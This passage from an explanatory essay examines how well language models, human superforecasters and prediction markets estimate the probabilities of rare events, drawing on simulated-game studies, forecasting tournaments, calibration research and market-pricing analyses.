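Every model's probabilities were too high on average in both games, and no model scored better than answering 5% every time. In Micropolis, the median model scored 0.105, about what it would have scored by answering 10% or 11% to every question. GPT-5.5 had the best score, equivalent to answering about 6% every time.

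The comparison with 5% is a stricter test than it looks, because choosing that number requires knowing that no event in the set is more likely than 5%. The base rate, which is the average true chance of the same question in the other cities or games, is a fairer comparison because it uses no knowledge of which events were rare in the world being forecast. However, it does use results from other worlds, which the models never saw.

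More capable models tended to overshoot less in Micropolis. The rank correlation between a model's mean tail forecast and its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks, was −0.68. But the weakest models weren't always the worst. Llama 4 Scout, at the bottom of the index, scored 0.132, while Qwen3.5-Flash, well above it, scored 0.599.

In FreeCiv, capability was more weakly related to the tail scores, and the data are compatible with no relation. Most models that did well on rare events gave low probabilities to everything. GPT-5 Nano had the second-best tail score but was the worst of all 24 models on 50 events that were almost certain to happen. A test of only rare events can't distinguish skill from a habit of giving low probabilities.

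### The number of questions in a prompt

The overestimates depended heavily on how Lee and colleagues asked the questions. In the main Micropolis run, each prompt contained 50 questions. For an appendix, they gave eight of the models the questions about five cities in batches ranging from 1 to 100.

| Questions per prompt | Excess bits on tail questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.137 |
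| 25 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.134 |

The forecasts for tail events were on average 15.1 percentage points too high with one question per prompt and 7.2 points too high with 50. The correlation between the forecasts and the true chances stayed between 0.60 and 0.65. The models seem to have ranked the events about equally well in every format while the general level of their answers changed, much as the public's estimates of extinction risk fell when the form changed.

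Some of the excess came from GPT-5 Mini copying an example in its instructions, which illustrated the answer format with two made-up probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03. The model answered exactly 0.65 almost a quarter of the time when it had only one question, but 2% of the time when it had two. Leaving out all answers of 0.65 lowers the one-question score from 0.241 to 0.208, so copying explains only part of the difference. A list of varied questions may also help a model distinguish very unlikely events from more likely ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

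In FreeCiv, asking up to 50 questions per prompt instead of one improved the average tail score from 0.556 to 0.332 but worsened the forecasts for likelier events. On ordinary questions that appeared in both runs, the mean forecast fell from 42% to 33%, although the mean true chance was 49%. Grouping apparently lowered the forecasts for likely and unlikely events alike. The two runs took place on different days and partly on different servers, so grouping may not be the only cause.

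The Micropolis prompt also stated that the models would be scored with the Brier score, which barely rewards precision in very small probabilities. Lee and colleagues did not test whether models answer differently when the prompt names the log score instead.

### Choosing questions by their true probability

The most serious objection is that Lee and colleagues chose questions using information the models didn't have. They sorted events by true probability, which depends on the complete state of the game, but the models saw only a summary of that state. Sorting by true probability rather than by a single outcome did avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

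Suppose 100 cities have identical reports, but the chance of a meltdown is 1% in 80 of them and 21% in the other 20, because of something the reports leave out. The best possible forecast from these reports is 5% for every city, the average of the true chances. If a researcher then looks only at the 80 cities with a low true chance, the forecast is five times the true chance, while for the other 20 it is too low. This is the same selection artefact as before, but it results from missing information instead of random error.

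FreeCiv shows how large the effect can be. The base rate should be about right on average across the whole pool of candidate questions. On the 300 tail questions, however, it averaged 17% and the models averaged 21%, while the true figure was 2%. So a method with no general bias can look eight times too high on this set, and most of the models' apparent overestimation could have the same cause.

The same data can also be made to show the opposite error, forecasts that are too low. On FreeCiv's ordinary questions, with true chances between 5% and 95%, the models gave 3,189 forecasts below 10%. These forecasts averaged 4.9%, but the events' true chances averaged 43.6%. This doesn't prove that models generally give likely events very low probabilities, because Lee and colleagues spread those questions evenly over the range and left out the rare events.

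Three findings from Micropolis are harder to dismiss. The batch experiment used the same cities and reports throughout, so missing information can't explain why the average excess was twice as large with one question per prompt as with 50. The models also read identical reports in the main run, yet their mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so the reports did not make a forecast of 30% unavoidable. Finally, the models that scored well on rare events in Micropolis tended to score well on ordinary questions too, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In FreeCiv that correlation was −0.70, as one would expect if low answers were mostly a habit.

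A better test would sort all 3,000 Micropolis forecasts by the forecast probability. If events forecast at 5% had a mean true probability of 2%, that would be real inflation and not the selection artefact. Lee and colleagues have released the questions, the true probabilities and the models' answers, so anyone can run this test.

### Little reasoning, no people and no politics

The models also reasoned little, because Lee and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest level wherever they could. When they tried a higher level with seven models, five improved slightly, but this test covered only ordinary FreeCiv questions, not rare events. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned at length despite the setting. It had the fourth-best Micropolis tail score, ahead of several more capable models, but still scored worse than a constant forecast of 5%. More reasoning would probably reduce the overestimates, but by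 an unknown amount.

No people took part in the study, so it can't show whether superforecasters would do better with the same reports. The models' errors don't measure human errors, even though people's estimates of small chances usually err in the same direction.

Games also differ from politics. Some Micropolis disasters occur at fixed rates written into the program, but treaties have no such rate. The models may have known these rates, since the program is public. Lee and colleagues tested them on 206 statements about the game. Models that knew more about it did better on ordinary questions than equally capable models that knew less, but had little or no advantage on rare events. This weakly suggests that ignorance of the game was not the main reason for the high forecasts for rare events, though the authors caution that the correlations can't establish this.

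There is some evidence that performance in simulations carries over to real events. Lee and colleagues ranked the models on all the tests combined, including a third test based on an epidemic model, and found that the ranking agreed closely with two real-world forecasting leaderboards and weakly with another. General ability may account for much of the agreement, and none of it is specific to rare events.

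One error did appear in both settings, but it was an underestimation. Lee and colleagues asked the models for a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding. Outcomes exceeded that number 56% of the time in FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead using historical records of American measles outbreaks. The measles data cover only fairly large outbreaks, which makes growth look harder to foresee than it was. Still, a model can overstate the chance of a rare event in a yes-or-no question and also underestimate how far a quantity will grow, so dividing every AI forecast of an unusual outcome by three would be a poor correction.

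Under light reasoning, many models gave rare events higher probabilities than their information justified, and the size of the excess depended on the prompt. This is a narrower result than "AI models overstate small chances tenfold". Someone who asks a model about a single treaty should therefore ask again, placing the question in a varied list and giving no sample answers to copy. If the forecast falls from 15% to 4%, neither figure is very reliable, but the treaty's rank among the other events may still be useful.

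The study provides little information about probabilities below 0.1%. It treated every tail forecast under 0.1% as 0.1%, and an event that never occurred in 1,000 replays could still have a true chance of up to 0.3%. Lowering this limit would take little computing time. A thousand replays of one city take less than two minutes on one processor core, so 100,000 would take about three hours, and an event with a 0.01% chance would then occur about ten times.

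People could take such a test as well. Before the company with the threatened product asks its five forecasters about a ban, it could give them questions about simulated cities, chosen without regard to the true chances, and compare their average forecast with the average true chance. It would have the results the same day. A forecaster whose answers were three times too high would learn something about how she uses the low end of the scale, but the company would still have to find out whether she knows enough about treaties to forecast a ban.

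## The record of experts and superforecasters on unlikely events

Nobody can rerun real politics the way Lee and colleagues reran their cities, so the human record consists of single forecasts of one-off events. Philip Tetlock assembled the first large collection. From the 1980s he asked political specialists for the probabilities of events over the next one, three or five years, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a forecast that extended past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic indicators.

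David Epstein reported in The Atlantic in 2019 that about 15% of the events Tetlock's experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened. The scale they used had only eleven steps, from 0 to 1 in tenths, so an expert who believed 3% would naturally have answered zero. Even if every such answer had meant 5%, the events happened three times as often as forecast. Random error can produce this pattern even when forecasters have no tendency to dismiss unlikely events, as the earlier example of the noisy forecaster showed.

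### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, began as one of five university teams in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. After two years the project, whose members included Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. Mellers and colleagues report that its methods produced forecasts 30% more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had access to classified information.

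Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions. For each forecast, they checked whether the outcome the forecaster considered most likely happened. Forecasters were 65.4% sure on average and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (the abstract gives 3%). The gap was 4.3 points for untrained people working alone and 0.7 for people who worked in teams and had an hour of probability training.

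Most of the overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts. Outcomes that forecasters were 95% sure of happened 90% of the time, and outcomes they were certain of happened 84% of the time. Most questions had two possible outcomes, so a 95% forecast for one meant a 5% forecast for the other. On those questions, outcomes given 5% happened about 10% of the time, and outcomes given 0% happened about 16% of the time. The 16% figure is close to the one for Tetlock's specialists, although these forecasters were far better calibrated overall.

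This record does not justify raising every forecast of 1% to 10% or more. About 38,600 forecasts expressed certainty, but they concerned at most 344 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could account for many of the wrong ones. Extreme forecasts were also much less accurate when made early in a question's life. Moore and colleagues compare these early forecasts to a batter "swinging for the fences", which suggests that some forecasters were gambling for a good score.

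The choice of questions matters even more. IARPA wanted difficult questions, so it rejected events that seemed to have less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance. Suppose the base rate judge's 1,000 questions were about proposed laws, ten of which passed, and an organiser kept only the 100 that looked like close calls. If those included eight of the ten that passed, her 1% forecasts on them would have come true 8% of the time. Anyone who gave 1% to a new IARPA question was disagreeing with the people who had chosen it. We can therefore learn a lot from the project's record about forecasts between 10% and 90%, but not how the same people would do on an ordinary list of proposed treaties and bans, most of which have little chance.

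### What rounding costs

If forecasters can't tell 3% from 7%, rounding their forecasts wouldn't make them less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this on more than 750,000 of the project's forecasts, and Mellers and colleagues summarise the results. Friedman's team divided the probability scale into seven ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier scores. They did this with equal ranges and with the unequal ranges that American intelligence analysts use.

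| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Increase, unequal steps | Increase, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

Rounding hurt the superforecasters most, so their finer distinctions contained real information. With seven equal steps, every forecast below 14% becomes 7%, a serious loss for a forecaster with good reason to say 1%. But according to Mellers and colleagues, the advantage of precise forecasts did not depend on extreme forecasts or on which of several proper scoring rules they used.

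This is the best evidence that skilled people can make finer distinctions than a list of verbal labels allows. It doesn't cover probabilities below 1%, because the finest scale in the test had 101 steps, about one per percentage point. Finer distinctions would hardly have changed the Brier scores anyway.

### Borders and bombs over 25 years

Some of Tetlock's early questions are more similar to questions about treaties and bans. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last of these periods ended in 2022.

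| | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a 25-year window | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Experts' mean Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' mean Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Events that happened despite an expert forecast below 50% | 2% | 9% |
| The same for non-experts | 4% | 10% |

Only one of the 42 nuclear questions with a five-year window (2.4%) resolved Yes, for Pakistan's tests in 1998. Across all three windows, the nuclear experts did better than the non-experts without raising more alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. Expertise made no significant difference on the border questions.

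The average forecast was too high for nuclear status and too low for borders, though the border error was statistically clear only for the five-year window. Range compression would produce this pattern if forecasters pulled their estimates for both kinds of event towards the same middling rate. However, the response scale makes the pattern hard to interpret. Some participants complained that it had no options between 0 and 10%, and the researchers told them to round down anything closer to 0 than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. The excess on nuclear questions must have come entirely from answers of 10% or more, and nobody can recover the probabilities behind the zeros.

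The calibration error in the Brier score was only 0.002 or 0.003 for every group. Because this is an average of squared errors, 0.002 corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points between forecast and frequency. That gap is small for an event with a 40% chance, but it is more than twice the probability of an event with a 2% chance.

The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that long-range forecasting skill exists on some topics. The study is still valuable because it shows that experts could tell likely from unlikely cases of rare political events.

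The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. This is very weak evidence that they were right, since 25 years without an attack is only 1.09 times as likely with an 11% chance of attack as with an 18% chance. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have had the worse log score, 3.21 compared with 2.63. They warn that an unexpected disaster will always hurt the reputation of the forecasters who dismissed it most firmly, however good the rest of those forecasters' record.

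The experts' short-range and long-range forecasts were also more consistent with each other than the non-experts' were, which suggests greater skill. A constant 5% chance per decade adds up to 40% over a century, and the experts' average for 100 years was 40%. The non-experts' 13% per decade would add up to 75%, but they said 42%. Averages can hide individual variation, and the risk may not be constant. But the non-experts seem to have given a figure for the first decade without considering what it implied for later ones.

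### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, thinks skill in forecasting tournaments is irrelevant to them. In 2022 he and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tries to assess extreme risks through sports-like contests. They recommend extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers restate the worry in *False Dichotomy Alert*: a forecaster who predicts next year's global temperature 10% more accurately is no help if he misses a one in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

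Their first reply is that the programme never had this goal. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and it chose questions in the middle range because nobody learns much from the rest. This describes the tournaments accurately. But in 2019 Mellers, Tetlock and their co-authors had also written that superforecasters should have "the loudest voices" when the stakes are high or the consequences dire. That advice covers many of the events their tournaments had left out, so Taleb was objecting to a position they had taken.

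Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Forecasters improve through feedback, and organisers find talent by comparing scores, but neither process works well if almost every question resolves No.

Part of that decline, however, comes from how the advantage is measured. If half of all events happen, a forecaster with perfect foresight beats one who always predicts the base rate by 0.25 Brier points. If 1% happen, the margin is 0.0099 points, and at 0.1% it is about 0.001. A forecaster's measured advantage therefore shrinks as events become rarer, even if her ability to recognise the dangerous cases stays the same.

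In the paper's illustration, a superforecaster who catches half of the events that happen also raises false alarms for about 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster who catches the same share. If these rates held and 1% of events happened, 3.1% of the superforecaster's alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6% of the ordinary forecaster's. Such an ability would therefore nearly double the share of alarms that are correct, though most would still be false.

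Suppose that only 0.1% of bans like the one threatening the company's product pass. The superforecaster's alarm would then raise the probability of a ban to about 0.3%, just short of the 0.4% at which a redesign breaks even. If he raised the alarm only for the strongest warning signs, catching 16% of the bans that pass and giving false alarms for about 2.3% of those that don't, his alarm would raise the probability to 0.7%. Skill at this level would be well worth paying for if it carried over to events this rare. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that nobody, including Taleb, had tested whether it does.

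Their other argument is that precaution depends on unstated judgments of probability. Taleb and his co-authors agree that some warnings are frivolous, and they limit their precautionary rule to systemic risks whose harm can multiply. But somebody still has to decide which warnings qualify. Opponents of genetically modified crops and opponents of the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator both warned of global catastrophe. Anyone who accepts one warning and dismisses the other is judging how plausible they are. If every such warning counted, any group could veto any technology by describing a frightening enough catastrophe.

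This seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Tetlock, Lu and Mellers might like. Applying a precautionary rule requires judging whether a risk is above some threshold, which is much easier than giving a calibrated probability. The company only has to know whether the chance of a ban is above 0.4%, so it doesn't need a forecaster who can distinguish 0.01% from 0.001%.

Taleb's objection is strongest where the size of the harm is also unknown. A ban would cost the company $50 million whatever else happened, so the company needs little more than the probability of a ban. A war could kill a hundred people or hundreds of millions, and a good forecast of whether it will start gives little indication of how many. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that such questions require log scores and forecasts of the whole range of outcomes.

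### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease answered questions about threats to humanity, the kind of question that IARPA had avoided. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

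The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament of 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on these. The best and worst of their groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Superforecasters had also outperformed the public in the earlier tournaments.

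Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A forecast of 0% always gets the best score on events that didn't happen, so losing to "no change" on them is not a sign of poor judgment. Losing to the trend formula reflects worse on the participants. Even their median forecasts, which were about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual ones, did not clearly beat it.

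The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100. Accuracy on those questions therefore doesn't help in choosing between the superforecasters' median of 1% for human extinction and the experts' 6%. The odds-format survey raised separate doubts about such answers.

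The superforecasters and experts also disagreed about a question that will be settled sooner, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't.

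### Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems

The participants' most striking errors were about AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI models actually achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
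| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on roughly the same event, had come closer. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, according to the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

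The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts, therefore exaggerates how surprising the results were. Like the ten questions about one treaty, the four outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven mathematical problems. Mathematicians solved one before AI became involved. In late 2024, 73 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that an AI would solve another before July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*), and none did. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve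 one, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents took 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

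On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted it.

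Even so, some questions about these events may stay open. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude part of the way and released computer code instead of a conventional paper. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. A forecaster who expected slow peer review could have given a late date without being wrong about the mathematics.

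### A bias about tails or about AI?

Good forecasters may have missed these events because they neglect unlikely events in general, or because they expected AI to progress more slowly than it did and so assigned small probabilities. If the first explanation is right, a 1% forecast for a treaty should also be raised, but the second gives no reason to change it.

An error in the central estimate is enough to produce a figure like the one for the Olympiad, even if the forecaster's beliefs about unlikely outcomes have the right shape. Suppose his beliefs about an AI's score follow a bell curve whose centre is two standard deviations too low. He will then put the chance of reaching a certain score at 2.3% when it is really 50%.

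In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A general neglect of unlikely events would not explain why people closer to the technology predicted more progress. It also would not explain the climate forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where participants expected too much change. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

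Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close to the results on most of the tests in its survey. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, though on the hacking test Cybench the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The scenario AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. Because the errors vary, a reader cannot correct every AI forecast by the same amount.

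Superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds about AI timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. If they had only been neglecting remote possibilities, they would have had less reason to give an earlier median date than the experts.

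None of this rules out some tail bias as well. The Millennium problems entered the discussion because AI solved them, and judging forecasts by their most famous failures is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. Separating the two explanations would require comparing all AI questions with forecasts below 5%, including the less noticed ones that resolved No, with questions on other subjects that had equally low forecasts.

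Forecasters' past misses, and any correction for them, don't carry over easily to political questions about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisited *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo published years earlier. The technical predictions had mostly held up, but most of the political and cultural ones had not. Being right about AI's abilities is therefore poor evidence that someone can forecast what governments will do about them.

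### The missing numbers below 5%

Calibration figures that separate forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 5% are scarce, although Metaculus and Good Judgment Inc. (a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project) both hold plenty of suitable forecasts. A chart with a single band from 0% to 5% would not be enough, because the larger forecasts in the band would hide any errors in the smallest ones.

The time left before a question's deadline also matters. The forecast that a treaty will take effect this year may start at 10% and fall to 1% by December. If a platform counts each day's forecast, many of its 1% forecasts will come from questions that are about to close, which are easy to judge because little time remains. Good calibration on those forecasts would not show that forecasters can recognise a 1% chance a year ahead. A useful table would give the number of separate events in each narrow probability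 band, how long before the deadline people made the forecasts, and how the organisation chose the questions.

### AI forecasters on real events

Alexander writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, both on the ForecastBench leaderboard and in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. The leading systems come from specialised companies, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. He adds that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. These questions matter for policy because a government wants to know what a ban would change as well as whether one will pass.

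Equal accuracy on ordinary questions is little evidence of equal accuracy on very small probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the difference between Metaculus' professional forecasters and someone who always says 50% at about 0.13 Brier points. That is about 1,600 times the expected penalty for saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1%. Two forecasters could therefore have nearly the same average score even if one of them overstated every 0.1% chance tenfold. In the simulated cities, where researchers could measure this kind of error, every model's average forecast for rare events was too high.

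An AI model erred in the other direction on the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Metaculus forecasters were expecting a proof around 2035. If the hazard rate were constant, a median about nine years away would imply a chance of roughly 0.8% in any 40 days, 17 times Claude's figure. A forecaster could reasonably have gone somewhat lower, expecting the chance to rise as AI improved, but Claude did not allow for that uncertainty.

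When Claude reviewed the forecast, it concluded that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking the question. People rarely ask whether someone will prove a 167-year-old conjecture in the next 40 days unless they have heard something. A company that asks about a ban in the week a minister proposes one also has a reason for asking, and it should tell its forecasters, human or AI, what that reason is.

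## What a low prediction-market price means

To estimate the chance of a ban, the company could also check a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, a YES contract pays $1 if the event happens, a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing contract pays nothing. The pair always pays $1 in total, so selling YES at 3 cents is in effect buying NO at 97 cents.

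People read a price of 3 cents as a 3% chance because anyone who believes otherwise seems to have a profitable trade. Traders who think the chance is 5% should buy and push the price up, while those who think it is 1% should sell and push it down. Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain in *Prediction Markets* (2004) that the price in a truly efficient market is the best available forecast, even if some traders are irrational.

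A market price need not match even the traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders care only about expected profit and stake everything on the side they favour. In that model, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p², so at 3 cents the average belief could be anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%. In models with more cautious traders, the price is closer to the average belief.

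### Why nobody sells at 3 cents

Suppose a contract on a ban costs 3 cents and settles in two years, and a trader believes it is worth 1 cent. She buys NO at 97 cents. Kalshi charges people who accept an existing offer 7% of p(1 − p), which here is 0.2 cents per contract. She could instead have put her money in a bond that pays 4% a year.

| | Cents per contract |
|---|---|
| Cost of NO, including the fee | 97.2 |
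| Expected payout | 99.0 |
| Expected gain | 1.8 |
| Interest lost over two years | 7.9 |
| Result compared with the bond | −6.1 |

The fee takes a tenth of her 2-cent advantage, and the lost interest is four times that advantage. At the rate given in River Markets' *Kalshi fees*, she could cut the fee to about 0.05 cents by posting her own offer and waiting for someone to accept it, but she would still do better with the bond. A trader who was certain that the ban would fail would also do better with the bond, because even before fees he would sell only at a price above 7.5 cents.

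Buyers face no such obstacle, because they tie up only 3 cents. Someone who believes the chance is 5% expects to earn about 1.5 cents more than the bond would pay, nearly half of what she paid. A low price is therefore stronger evidence against a much higher chance than against a much lower one.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which beliefs lead people to stay out of the market. If a contract costs p dollars, and a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to β dollars by the time the contract settles, people neither buy nor sell when they put the event's probability between 1 − (1 − p)β and pβ. At a price of 3 cents and a β of 1.08, that range includes every probability from zero to about 3.2%.

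Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). If the interest matched the bond's, the trader would again expect to gain 1.8 cents, or slightly less than 1% a year. That is a small reward for risking her whole stake, and it disappears if the true chance is 3%.

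Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders because too few long-running markets had resolved to measure the effect of interest directly. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in theory. Paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging, but the simulated traders may be more rational than people, and a bias of 0.72 points would matter a great deal for a contract worth 1 cent.

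### Whole cents, thin trading and willing buyers

Kalshi contracts trade only at whole cents, from 1 to 99. If an event has a 0.1% chance, the lowest possible price is ten times what the contract is worth. Kalshi also rounds the fee on each order up to the next cent, so a trader who sells a single contract at 3 cents pays a 1-cent fee.

Many markets also have little trading. Bürgi and colleagues studied only Kalshi contracts with at least $1,000 of trading, and the median total was still $8,982. In one inflation market, the last trade was at 28 cents, but the best price on offer for a YES contract was 32 cents, and $33.60 was enough to buy every contract at that price. When buyers offer 1 cent for a contract and sellers ask 5, the last trade could imply a 1% or a 5% chance of the same event.

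Some buyers willingly pay more for a contract than they think it is worth, perhaps for a small chance at a large payout or as insurance. A business that would lose $50 million from a ban might pay 3 cents for a contract that pays out if the ban happens, even if it believes the contract is worth 1 cent, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Page and Clemen add that some traders may want to influence the public or the press through the price.

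### The favourite–longshot bias

Racetrack bettors pay more for long shots than their frequency of winning justifies, and less for favourites. Researchers have known about this favourite–longshot bias since 1949. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) analysed all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for random bets and 5.5% for bets on the favourite in every race.

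The two main explanations are that bettors misjudge small probabilities, or that they judge them correctly but enjoy risk enough to accept a worse return. Data on simple bets can't show which is right, because either explanation can fit any set of odds if we assume a suitable pattern of misjudgment or taste for risk.

Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to combination bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first and second horses in order. If one horse is at 4 to 1 and another at 9 to 1, bettors act as if the first wins one race in five and the second one in ten. When the first horse wins, the second should beat the rest one time in eight (1/10 divided by the remaining 4/5). Multiplying 1/5 by 1/8 gives 1 in 40, or odds of 39 to 1, and the same calculation for the reverse order gives 44 to 1. The average odds in the data matched both figures. Bettors who like risk would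 have accepted shorter odds, because they pay extra for riskier bets.

The misjudgment theory came closer to the actual price for 58% of 197,551 exactas and for 71% of 137,756 trifectas, which are bets on the first three horses in order. But the test assumes that bettors judge each stage separately. If they judge the combination as a single event, both theories predict the same odds. Snowberg and Wolfers also accept that their "misperceptions" could be preferences about gambles, like the decision weights of prospect theory, rather than mistaken beliefs.

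### Kalshi and Polymarket

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, covering at most the last ten days before each market closed. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, including fees. The straight line they fitted to the YES contracts implies that those priced at 10 cents win about 8.6% of the time, those at 5 cents 3.4% and those at 3 cents 1.4%. The line gives a negative win rate at 1 cent, so it can't be right for the lowest prices.

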